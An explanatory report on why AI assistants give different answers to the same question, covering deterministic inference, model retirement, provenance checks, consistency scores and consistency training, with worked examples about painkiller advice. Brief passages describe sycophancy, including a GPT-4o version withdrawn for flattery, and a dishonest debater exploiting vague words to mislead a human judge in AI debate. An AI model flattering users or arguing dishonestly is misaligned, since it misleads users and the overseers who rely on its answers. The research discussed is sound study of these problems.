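Yuan and colleagues found larger effects in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They ran four small models on maths and programming tests at a temperature of 0, in twelve set-ups that combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. In BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024, a maths competition, had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the set-ups. The length of its answers to the same problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

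The nine-point difference in accuracy on AIME is only about three problems, because the test has 30. On MATH500, a larger maths test, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point, but the wording of over 90% of its answers still diverged at some point in BF16, against 2.2% in FP32. Running everything in FP32 doubles the memory and time, so Yuan and colleagues suggest storing the model in BF16 and converting each part to FP32 just before using it. With this method, under 3.4% of answers diverged, and it needed 34% less memory than full FP32.

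These models have seven or eight billion parameters, and the experiment changed the hardware as well as the load, so the figures aren't estimates for ChatGPT or Claude. But they show why long answers are harder to reproduce. Each extra token is another chance for two possible tokens to be almost equally likely, and a different token early in a long answer has more text after it to affect.

### Deterministic software and commercial services

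An organisation that runs its own model can now get exact repeats much of the time. The two best-known free programs for serving open models, vLLM and SGLang, both have a deterministic mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes its mode as in beta, and SGLang's is off by default. Both programs can also repeat replies above a temperature of 0 if the operator sets a *seed*, a number that fixes the sequence of random picks. Anna and Ben could therefore get different replies from different seeds, and the operator could still reproduce each one.

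The main drawback of determinism is slower output, and estimates of the slowdown vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang. In Xin and colleagues' tests, the two programs' deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, though the worst cases came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. Their own system, Detent, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps the fast routines and fixes only the few settings that would otherwise change with the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) reduces the slowdown by making only chosen requests deterministic. It generates tokens at full speed, checks them with a fixed order of addition, and goes back if they don't match. An operator could use this kind of approach for medical questions but not for poems.

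These modes don't work for every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw scores that a model gives each possible next token while varying the batch, the splitting of prompts and the reuse of earlier work. With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. SGLang's passed with one attention routine, but with another its scores matched in only 3 of 384 cases on one test. With Gemma3-4B, both programs failed some comparisons of every kind, though vLLM lists Gemma 2, but not Gemma 3, among its tested models. A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change a word, but an operator who assumes that the mode works may be wrong. Qin and colleagues' own system passed all 5,488 of its comparisons and comes with a machine-checked proof, but it runs slower than the standard software.

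Developers have their own reason to fix this. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own replies, and training can fail if the program that writes the replies and the program that learns from them round differently. In one of Xin and colleagues' runs with standard software, the model's reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436, while the run with matching arithmetic stayed stable and reached 0.843. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built batch-invariant code into both training and serving, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as minimal. Users could get repeatability as a by-product.

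The leading commercial services have so far moved away from repeatable output. In 2023 OpenAI introduced a seed setting that it said would make output "mostly deterministic", along with a code that changed whenever the company altered its servers' configuration. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, warned that replies could vary even when the seed and the code matched. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that the company has marked the setting as deprecated in an older interface and left it out of the newer one. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not accept a custom temperature.

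Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its developer interface and advises developers to guide the model with instructions instead, according to its *Model deprecations*. Developers therefore can't request the most likely token every time from GPT-6 Astra or the newest Claude models, even if the arithmetic were fully reproducible. Cohere still offers a seed but warns that model updates may invalidate it.

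### What an operator would have to freeze

Batch invariance removes one cause of variation, but a replay also needs everything else that shaped the reply.

| What has to stay the same | How a later replay could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | The operator has retired the model |
| The serving software and its settings | An update adds the numbers in a different order |
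| The type and number of chips | New hardware rounds differently |
| The temperature and seed | The software makes different random picks |
| The hidden instructions | The operator has added a rule about medicines |
| Memory and earlier messages | Anna has since mentioned that she takes warfarin |
| Retrieved pages | The NHS has edited its page, or the search finds another one |
| The date given to the model | The model treats old guidance as current, or the reverse |

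Without batch invariance, the operator would also have to store the other requests that shared the server and replay them with the same timing. That would be impractical, and it would mean keeping strangers' conversations to reproduce Anna's.

The hidden instructions, memory, retrieved pages and date are all text, so an operator can easily save them with the reply. Anna can't save them herself because she never sees most of them. The weights, software and hardware are harder to preserve because they have to keep working together. Even Detent's exact repeats are limited to one deployment with the same model and settings.

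Commercial models are also retired quickly. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail after that. The version of Claude Opus 4.1 dated 5 August 2025 retired on 5 August 2026. If someone complained about its advice eighteen months after receiving it, nobody outside the company could run the model. The model behind a name can also change. OpenAI offers developers "chat-latest", which follows the model in ChatGPT, and changed the model behind that name on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026.

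In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, including retired ones, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote at the time that this went beyond anything he had seen from other AI labs. But the promise doesn't cover keeping the models running. Anthropic explains that the cost and complexity of offering models to the public grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves.

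Anthropic has made one exception, for Claude Opus 3, which retired in January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still chat with the model and that developers can apply for access. The company chose it partly because users were fond of it, and did not commit to doing the same for other models. With stored weights, a court or researcher could one day persuade the company to run an old model again, if suitable software and hardware were still available.

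### Storing an answer and replaying it

Saving a reply is far easier than any of this. A 500-token answer takes up about two kilobytes, so a million of them would fit on a cheap memory stick. Regenerating one means loading the whole model. Xin and colleagues used four high-end GPUs to run Llama-3.1-70B, and the largest models need more. If Anna only wants to show Ben what she read on Monday, a saved copy is enough.

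Replay is useful when somebody doubts where the text came from. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that the model name attached to a reply from a hosted service is only a claim by the provider. *AEX* (2026) cites an audit of unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, in which 45.83% of the endpoints tested failed a check of the model's identity. That figure is weak evidence about the official services, but it shows that a record can preserve every word and still name the wrong model. *AEX* proposes that providers attach signed evidence linking each request to its reply. This would stop Ben from altering the text and the provider from disowning it, though it wouldn't by itself prove that the named model wrote the reply.

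*DiFR* (2025) explains that a checker with batch-invariant code and the same hardware can test where an answer came from by running the model once and seeing whether the output matches exactly. A match doesn't show that the answer is right. Without batch invariance, a mismatch could mean that somebody altered the text, that the provider used a cheaper model, or just that the server was busy. So repeatability can matter even to people who never want to see the same answer twice, because it rules out server load as the cause of a mismatch.

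The checker also needs the weights, which companies like OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI services, concludes that outsiders can only compare a closed model with their own past samples of it. The comparison can show that the model has changed, but not which model wrote a particular reply.

The provider can get around this by committing itself in advance. Under the scheme in *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its model, which reveals nothing about the weights but would not match any other model. It also records some of the model's internal scores as the model writes, and sends the user a fingerprint of those records. An auditor can later check the records against both fingerprints. The records take up about one kilobyte per token, so the 500-token reply would need about 500 kilobytes, roughly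 250 times the size of its text. The provider can delete them after a set period if nobody asks for an audit.

Another option is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets a provider prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. One such system, zkLLM, works for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but each proof can take up to 15 minutes, which is too slow for routine chat. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims for a proof that anyone could check on an ordinary computer and that would cover the hidden instructions and the sampling rule as well as the weights. The provider would have to create the proof while it still had the evidence of the original run. Anna could then keep the proof with her saved reply and use it to check which model had written the advice, even after the operator had retired that model.

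## Tests of whether the substance of answers stays the same

Proving which model wrote Anna's advice doesn't show whether Ben would get the same advice, especially since people rarely word a question the same way. Researchers therefore also test whether the substance of an answer stays the same when the wording changes.

### How researchers score consistency

These tests start with a set of questions that should all get the same answer, such as several wordings of the painkiller question. Testers ask the model each one in a fresh conversation. A person or a program then groups the replies by meaning, and a formula turns the groups into a score.

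Suppose ten people ask an AI assistant whether they can take ibuprofen and paracetamol together. It tells seven of them that they can (answer A) and three that they should leave a few hours between the two (answer B). The top row of the table gives three common scores for these replies, and the other rows give the scores for other splits between A and B.

| Replies | Share of the commonest answer | Pairwise agreement | Entropy |
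|---|---|---|---|
| 7 A, 3 B | 70% | 0.53 | 0.88 bits |
| 7 A, 1 B, 1 C, 1 D | 70% | 0.47 | 1.36 bits |
| 5 A, 5 B | 50% | 0.44 | 1 bit |

The simplest score is the share of people who get the most common answer, but it doesn't measure how much the other answers vary. If seven out of ten people get answer A, the score is 70% whether the other three all get answer B or get three different answers.

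Pairwise agreement is the chance that two of the ten people, picked at random, got the same advice. Ten replies make 45 pairs. The seven replies giving advice A make 21 matching pairs and the three giving advice B make 3, so the score is 24/45, or 0.53. Even a 5–5 split would score 0.44, so the replies are closer to a coin toss than they appear from the score alone.

Entropy measures how hard it is to predict the next answer. For the 7–3 split it is −(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3), or 0.88 bits. A score of 0 means that every reply matches, and a score of 1 can mean an even split between two answers. Entropy rises as the minority replies divide among more answers, so it can be high even when there is a clear majority. The 7–1–1–1 split has a higher entropy than the 5–5 split, although most people got the same advice in the 7–1–1–1 split.

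All three scores treat every disagreement as equally serious, so they would be the same if answer B were "never combine them". Ten replies are also a small sample. If the model gave answer A 70% of the time in the long run, another ten replies could easily include from five to nine As.

Some studies skip the grouping and report how much a model's accuracy changes between wordings. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) repeats an earlier objection to this measure. One model might give the same wrong answer to every wording, while another gives a different wrong answer each time. Both have zero accuracy for every wording, so the measure gives them the same score.

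### Deciding whether two replies mean the same thing

The grouping step is easy to get wrong. Many researchers automate it with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Two replies with nearly identical lists have a similarity score close to 1.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) checked how well similarity scores separate different ideas. It compared replies that answered the same request in different ways, such as a metaphor likening time to a river and another likening it to a thief. Such pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. So the average of 0.93 that Dalla Pria and colleagues found for answers about bird flu is reassuring, but it can't by itself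 rule out contradictions.

A language model can also judge whether two replies agree. A good model is less likely to miss the word "not", but many replies don't fit into a single group. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time, 132 of the replies offered several metaphors. A medical reply such as "Yes, though some people prefer to leave a few hours between them" is partly answer A and partly answer B, so a strict judge and a lenient one could give the same ten replies quite different scores.

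The questions can be faulty too. If two wordings mean slightly different things, the model may be right to answer them differently. Researchers often use a language model to write the wordings, so they need to check them by hand.

### Repeating the same question

The simplest test is to repeat a question exactly. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 cases in which a panel of US federal appeals judges had split over who should win. They had a model summarize each case in five paragraphs, changing the names and including the best arguments for both sides. They then gave each summary to three models 20 times at a temperature of 0, asking each time which party should win.

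Claude 3.5 gave contradictory answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model with a fixed temperature of 1, did so on 14 of the 50 questions it received. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in them. The answers gave the arguments different weight from one run to the next.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare this instability to the case of James Shull, a Virginia judge who lost his job for deciding a custody dispute with a coin toss. The comparison is a little harsh, because their test counts a question as unstable even if 19 of the 20 answers agree, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 gave nearly unanimous answers to many questions. The percentage of questions counted as unstable also depends on the number of repeats. If a model gives a minority answer 5% of the time, that answer has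 a 64% chance of appearing in 20 runs but only a 23% chance in five.

The cases were hard enough to divide experienced judges, and the models date from 2024. Newer models still vary on much easier questions. When Kousar and colleagues tested models on everyday painkiller questions, the most consistent model departed from its usual verdict in about one run in sixteen.

### Rewording and translating the question

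In 2021, before ChatGPT's release, Yanai Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel, a collection of fill-in-the-blank statements of fact with several wordings of each. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr gave GPT-4 four wordings of each of 104 questions about the future. On 12.5% of the questions, its highest and lowest probabilities were more than 20 percentage points apart. The researchers also repeated questions four times without rewording them, and found that randomness explained less than 20% of these large differences and wording explained the rest.

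The effect of rewording also depends on which words change. In another of their experiments, a small model read lists of facts from human rights cases and predicted whether there had been a violation. Its verdicts rarely changed when the researchers reworded a fact at random, but half of its "no violation" verdicts flipped when they reworded the fact it relied on most. Tests that use random rewordings may therefore overstate how steady a model would be for a user who happens to reword a fact it relies on heavily.

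*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models by asking for a probability directly and also asking for the parts needed to calculate it. For example, after reading a news source's track record, a model might give a 70% chance that the source is careful. It might also give a claim from that source a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 40% if it is careless. Together, these answers imply that the claim has a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75%, chance of being true. If the model answers 60% when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent.

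GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Potash then asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that..." and "How likely is it that...", to see how much the gap changed. For a probability near 50%, the typical change was equivalent to about 4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 8 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 15 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Some of this may be ordinary sampling variation, which occurs even when the wording stays the same.

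The rewordings also helped separate two problems that look alike in a single test. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap. GLM's gap mostly varied around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of it. Much of Gemini's gap remained whatever the wording, so asking again would not help.

Translation changes a question more than rewording does. *OptimismBench* (2026) includes pairs of questions in which some factor gets stronger, so the probability should move in a predictable direction. Gemini 3 Flash got the direction wrong in 33% of 72 pairs in English and 47% in Japanese. Claude Haiku 4.5 varied less, getting between 26% and 34% wrong in each of ten languages. If a model orders a pair correctly in one language and incorrectly in another, its answer to at least one of the two questions must have changed. However, these error rates are not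 a direct comparison of the answers that English and Japanese speakers get.

### Pushback and the identity of the user

Tests for sycophancy work in much the same way. The researcher keeps the task fixed, changes only what the user seems to believe, and measures how far the answer moves towards that belief. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that each reply can look sensible by itself, so the problem appears only when someone compares the replies. They argue for training models on related questions together, but present no new measurements. They note that sycophancy has persisted in commercial products, and that OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after users grew frustrated with its flattery.

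Pushback is harder to score because a change of answer can be good. The first answer may have been wrong, or the user may have added a relevant fact, as Anna does when she objects that she has a stomach ulcer. A fair test should therefore challenge both right and wrong answers with an objection that adds no information, such as "Are you sure?" A model that gives up both equally often is only responding to the pressure. A model that never changes its answer would pass a simple consistency test, but users couldn't correct it.

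A test of user identity keeps the question the same and changes who seems to be asking. Some changes, such as adding a prescription for warfarin, should affect the answer, and others shouldn't. Pres and colleagues use *invariance* for the rule that a change in the question should leave the answer the same, and *equivariance* for the rule that it should change the answer in a particular way. A consistent assistant would ignore Anna's politics and warn her about warfarin however she worded the question.

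The test is only as good as the rule behind it, and some rules are open to dispute. For example, a nurse and a teenager might both ask about the maximum dose of a drug. Giving them different levels of detail could be good teaching or unfair treatment, and the score depends on which view the tester takes.

### Why creative answers can be too alike

For requests with no right answer, researchers complain instead that replies are too similar. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 replies from each model to each request, at a temperature of 1, which allows plenty of variety. In 79% of cases, one model's replies to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.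 Jiang and colleagues worry that people who get their ideas from assistants will gradually come to think alike.

Schaeffer and colleagues think this evidence is weaker than it looks. Jiang and colleagues used unrelated replies, which have a similarity of between 0.1 and 0.2, as a reference point. But replies to the same request share a topic and a style, so they score about 0.7 even when their ideas differ. Some sameness remains beyond this, since pairs in the original data passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. People also repeat themselves, and have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, but nobody knows how similar their answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

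Their own collection still shows a lot of repetition. Among replies from 15 newer models that settled on one metaphor for time, 85% used a river.

These results are compatible with the legal ones, partly because the two studies measure different things. Two legal analyses can share nearly all their reasoning but end with different winners. Their embeddings would probably be very similar, while Blair-Stanek and Van Durme would count them as a contradiction.

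People also want factual answers to be more consistent than creative ones. Most doctors would call an assistant unreliable if it gave only 85% of people the same advice about a dose, since about one person in seven would get something else. An assistant that gave the same metaphor to 85% of poets would be too repetitive.

The same process may well produce both results. The model samples from a probability distribution, so it repeats itself when one answer is much more likely than the rest, such as a river as a metaphor for time. Its answers vary when two are nearly tied, as in a court case that split a panel of judges, where both sides have good arguments.

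Users can get more variety by asking for it. The most effective prompt Schaeffer and colleagues tried reduced the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the replies they could classify. The number of different ideas didn't clearly rise, so the models may have been spreading their replies more evenly over the same few ideas.

### Consistent answers can be wrong

A model can score well on every test described so far and still give bad answers. In the legal study, Claude 3.5 contradicted itself on about a quarter as many questions as GPT-4o, but both models correctly picked the side that had won in court only about 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

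Pairs of models gave the same verdict in 70% to 79% of comparisons, far more often than any model agreed with the court. The models may have learned from similar legal texts, or the summaries may have accidentally favoured one side. In either case, a user who compared two assistants' verdicts and found that they matched would have felt more confident without being much more likely to be right.

Forecasting provides more extreme examples. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, point out that a model can pass several of their tests by giving every event a probability of 50%. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, describe a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. Those forecasts would never contradict each other, but they would be useless.

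### Checks that need no answer key

Inconsistency is more informative than consistency. If an assistant tells Anna that a combination is safe and tells Ben, in the same situation, that it is dangerous, we know that at least one answer is wrong even if we don't know the right one.

Fluri and colleagues turned this idea into a general method for judging models whose knowledge may exceed their examiners'. The examiner finds questions whose true answers must be related in a certain way, then checks whether the model's answers are related that way too. For example, a team's chance of winning the World Cup can't be higher than its chance of getting through the group stage.

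The first test was on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. Rotating the board makes no difference to a position with no pawns or castling, so the program should rate both versions equally. In about 20% of 200,000 positions, the ratings differed by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, and in 0.09% they differed by more than 0.5. A search that bred difficult positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling, so a random test may find no failures even when they exist.

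The same method works for decisions about people. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and asked whether each should get bail. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail but would have granted it if the suspect's record had been worse. Hardly anyone would defend that pattern, even if they disagree about who deserves bail.

These checks are useful for forecasts because the right answer may not be known for years. Paleka and colleagues score a contradiction by how much money someone could make from it. Suppose a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each of winning the same election. At those odds, a gambler could sell the model two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Democrats win and the other paying $1 if the Republicans win. The gambler would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, whoever won. Philosophers call such a set of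 bets a *Dutch book*, and a forecaster's probabilities are free of contradictions exactly when nobody can make one against them.

Paleka and colleagues used ten kinds of consistency check and compared the results with each model's *Brier score*, the average squared difference between its forecasts and what happened. Models with fewer contradictions tended to forecast better, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 depending on the questions and the scoring method. The correlation also varied widely by check. It reached 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities on one set of questions, but was negative on another set for the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Part of the overall correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

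Andrews and Sarkar found a similar link in 15 models that forecast share prices. The guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2, and the ranking by profit closely matched the ranking by accuracy. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed reliably in consistency, but only 32 did in accuracy. Irrelevant details in the question could increase the contradictions tenfold, and even a real news headline about the company made them worse.

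*LLM-as-a-Prophet*, a 2025 study of forecasting, found little inconsistency in most models on two simple checks. Those checks compare the possible outcomes of a single event, which is probably easier than staying consistent across separate conversations. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4 contradicted itself less when they told it to work out the opposite question and answer both together. Large contradictions between an event and its opposite fell from 10.9% of pairs to 2.9%, though answers to reworded questions became slightly less consistent. Anna and Ben ask in separate chats, so the model can't compare its answers to them.

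A contradiction also doesn't show which answer is wrong. Potash could investigate this because every question had a known answer. Within every model, bigger gaps went with bigger errors, partly because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's two answers were far apart, the probability calculated from the parts was usually closer to the truth than the direct answer. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the direct answer tended to be better. An operator could therefore use a large gap to warn users that an answer may be unreliable, but would have to study each model before choosing between the two answers. The check also takes more calls to the model, with five instead of one even for a question with two possible explanations.

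Removing the contradictions doesn't necessarily make the answers better. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, asked a model without special training to reconcile a set of related forecasts from GPT-5.1. The new forecasts had no contradictions, but their Brier score was 4% worse. Another method they tried improved both consistency and the Brier score.

### Cross-examination in AI debate

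AI safety researchers also use contradictions in *debate*, a proposed way to supervise models that know more than people. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a human judge picks the winner. Researchers hope the honest side can expose any false claim, but a dishonest debater can use a vague word in one sense and later in another.

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a man has taken too much paracetamol. He took six tablets on Monday afternoon and evening, and six more before noon on Tuesday. The label allows eight in any 24 hours. The dishonest debater argues that the man took only six tablets in a day, and that the label allows eight in a day. The first claim is true only if a day runs from midnight to midnight, while the second is about any 24 hours. If the honest debater attacks either claim, the dishonest one can choose the meaning of "day" that protects it.

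Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed *cross-examination* to prevent this. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which one debater questions a copy of its opponent from two moves earlier. The copy predates the attack, so it can't choose a meaning of "day" to suit its reply. If it says "midnight to midnight", the honest debater can show that the label uses a different meaning. If it says "any 24 hours", then by that definition the man took twelve tablets in a day. If the copy and the current debater disagree, the judge can see the contradiction.

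This is easy to set up with a language model. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) explains that the operator can run several copies of the model that can't communicate, or remove the earlier messages before asking. The paper also proves that cross-examination can greatly reduce the judge's work. One debater writes out a long calculation, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step.

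Anna can run a similar test by opening a new chat with memory turned off and repeating her question without her objections. If the assistant gives its original answer, it may have changed that answer earlier only because she pushed. But the answers could also differ by chance, since models sometimes answer identical questions differently. Random variation is also a problem in debate, where an honest debater could contradict its earlier copy and appear to be lying. Cross-examination therefore works best with models that are already fairly consistent.

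It also can't catch every bad argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the remaining problem of *obfuscated arguments*, in which a debater breaks a claim into many smaller ones and only one is false, but neither side knows which. Every copy of the debater could then give the same answers, leaving the honest side with no contradiction to show the judge.

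## Experiments in training models to answer consistently

Besides testing models for contradictions, researchers have tried to train the contradictions away. A trainer can compare thousands of pairs of answers, while people like Anna and Ben would each see only one answer from a pair. *Consistency training* rewards a model for giving matching outputs to related inputs, usually without anyone supplying the right answer. The published experiments mostly use open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial assistants.

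### A score for pairs of answers

In ordinary training, a trainer shows the model a question with a good answer, or scores the model's own reply, and adjusts the model to make good replies more likely. Because this method treats each answer separately, it can't directly penalize contradictions between answers.

Pres and colleagues therefore propose adding a second term to the training goal. For two related questions, the trainer looks for the model that maximizes

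L(θ) + λ × E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)]

- θ (theta) stands for the model's weights, and L(θ) is the ordinary training score, such as how well the model reproduces good answers.
- x₁ and x₂ are the two questions, and y₁ and y₂ are the model's answers to them.
- φ (phi) is the consistency function. In its simplest form it is 0 if the answers fit together as they should and −1 if they don't.
- E means the average over the answers the model might give, since it samples them at random.
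- λ (lambda) sets how much consistency counts compared with the ordinary score.

Suppose x₁ is "Can I take ibuprofen with paracetamol?" and x₂ is "Is it OK to have paracetamol on top of ibuprofen?" The model answers "yes" to x₁ 90% of the time and to x₂ 60% of the time, and otherwise answers "wait". The two answers match 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time, so the average φ is −0.42. If training raises the rate of "yes" answers to x₂ to 90%, the answers match 82% of the time and the average φ improves to −0.18.

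Lowering the first figure to 60% would also treat the two wordings equally, but the answers would then match only 52% of the time, which is worse than before. The formula therefore rewards the model for being decisive as well as even-handed, even on questions where the evidence is balanced. It also doesn't measure whether the answers are true. A model that always says "wait" or always says "yes" gets a perfect 0, so the trainer needs L(θ) to keep the answers good.

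Someone still has to define φ. Pres and colleagues expect that a language model can serve as the judge, because checking whether two answers agree is much easier than writing a good one. Checking is probably easier for most pairs, but the model trained on the judge's decisions would pick up its strictness and other tendencies.

Trainers often generate answers and train the model only on those that pass a consistency check, instead of optimizing the formula directly.

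### Ignoring the user's hints

In 2024, Chua and colleagues introduced one of the simplest methods, which aims to reduce sycophancy. The trainer asks a neutral question, such as "Is it safe to mix these?", and saves the model's answer. The trainer then adds a hint to the question ("I'm sure it's dangerous to mix these, isn't it?") and trains the model to give the saved answer anyway. This saves work because nobody has to check whether the saved answer is right, but the model also learns to repeat any mistakes in it.

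In 2025 Irpan and colleagues applied the comparison to the model's internal *activations*, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token as the model reads a prompt. Their method trains the model until the hinted question produces nearly the same activations as the neutral one.

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) added two more internal targets. One is attention, which determines which earlier tokens the model draws on, and the other is the values inside each layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. They tested all four methods for sycophancy on five models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. One test measured how much biasing cues still swayed the answers, with lower scores being better. Matching attention scored 0.019 and matching the feed-forward values scored 0.19, both better than training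 on saved answers. Irpan's method did best on another sycophancy test.

The saved-answer method was more dependable on other problems. When a user rejected every answer for up to 20 turns, Gemma-3-27B began to write replies that sounded distressed. Training on calm answers nearly eliminated these replies, while all three internal methods made them more common than they were without training. In another test, a prompt full of biographical facts about a notorious person could lead the model to answer as that person. Training on saved answers and matching the feed-forward values both stopped this, but matching the values also made the model's answers worse when the facts described somebody harmless.

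Training a model on saved answers to make it resist *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around safety training, also made it less sycophantic.

### Voting across rewordings

The saved-answer method needs a neutral version of the question to copy from. Often there isn't one, because Anna's wording and Ben's are equally good. Flip-Flop Consistency, a method from Hejabi and colleagues, uses the majority answer instead. It puts each question to the model in 4 to 15 wordings and takes the answer that more than half of them produce. It then trains the model to give that answer to every wording. Where the model was unsure or gave a different answer, the training also moves its responses closer to the majority responses it was most confident in. If no answer has a majority, the method skips the question.

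The experiments covered 11 sets of classification tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and two models with 3 billion parameters each. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, agreement between answers to different wordings rose by an average of 11.6 percentage points, and the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, rose by 8.9 points. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B gained 14.2 points in agreement and 8.0 in F1. The majority vote accounted for nearly all of the improvement, since training Qwen on the majority answer alone raised agreement by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4. An older method, which pulls the model's output for each wording towards the average across all wordings, left Qwen's agreement slightly lower than before.

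Earlier research may explain why accuracy improved even though nobody supplied a correct answer. It had found that a model's correct answers tend to recur across wordings while its mistakes vary, so the majority answer is right more often than a single answer. But when the majority answer is wrong, voting can reinforce the mistake.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers to a question contain a fault, and the trainer takes three independent answers and goes with the majority. The majority will have the fault if all three answers do, which has a chance of 0.6³, or 21.6%, or if exactly two do, which has a chance of 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The total is 64.8%, so a model trained on the majority answers would have the fault more often than before. If the fault starts at 30%, the total is 2.7% + 18.9%, or 21.6%, so the vote makes it less common. Both effects get stronger as the number of answers in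 each vote increases.

| Fault rate before the vote | After a vote of 3 | After a vote of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 78.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 5.0% |

Real answers are less independent than this, because the same tendencies in the model affect its answers to every wording. The rates also apply to each question separately. If a model has a fault in 30% of its answers overall because it always makes the mistake on three questions in ten and never on the others, voting will change nothing, however many wordings are used.

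The effect appears in Hejabi's data. Qwen's majority answers had an F1 score of only 59.5, so many of the answers it learned from were wrong. On two tests, training made the model slightly more consistent but slightly less accurate. On a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, agreement rose from 74.3% to 75.2% while F1 fell from 42.4 to 41.7. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0% while F1 fell from an already low 11.5 to 10.0.

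### Agreement across languages

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, worked with 26 languages and nine models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They avoid voting and combine probabilities instead. The new probability of an answer is proportional to

(its old probability in this language) × (its old probability in the other language)^β

where β sets how strongly the other language pulls. The first factor anchors the model to its old behaviour.

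For example, a model might answer the painkiller question with "yes" 80% of the time in English and 40% of the time in Swahili, and otherwise say "wait". With β at 1, "yes" gets 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and "wait" gets 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which rescales to a 73% chance of "yes" in both languages. The model now favors the English answer in both because it was more confident in English. This is useful if the model is more accurate when it is more confident, as Liu and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-14B, whose probabilities were much more spread out on the questions it got wrong.

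Training that model on 12 languages together raised its consistency score on a general knowledge test from 68.6 to 79.2 out of 100. Its accuracy rose by 4.0 points in English and by 9.6 in the other languages. Four other models' consistency scores rose by 2.7 to 9.4 points. An earlier method based on majority voting between languages raised consistency by only 0.3 to 4.2 points on the same models and often lowered accuracy, perhaps because it gave answers in languages the model handled badly the same weight as answers in languages it handled well.

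The improvement also carried over to new subjects. After training on 390 questions about high-school microeconomics, Qwen2.5-14B became about 11 points more consistent on subjects such as anatomy and college mathematics.

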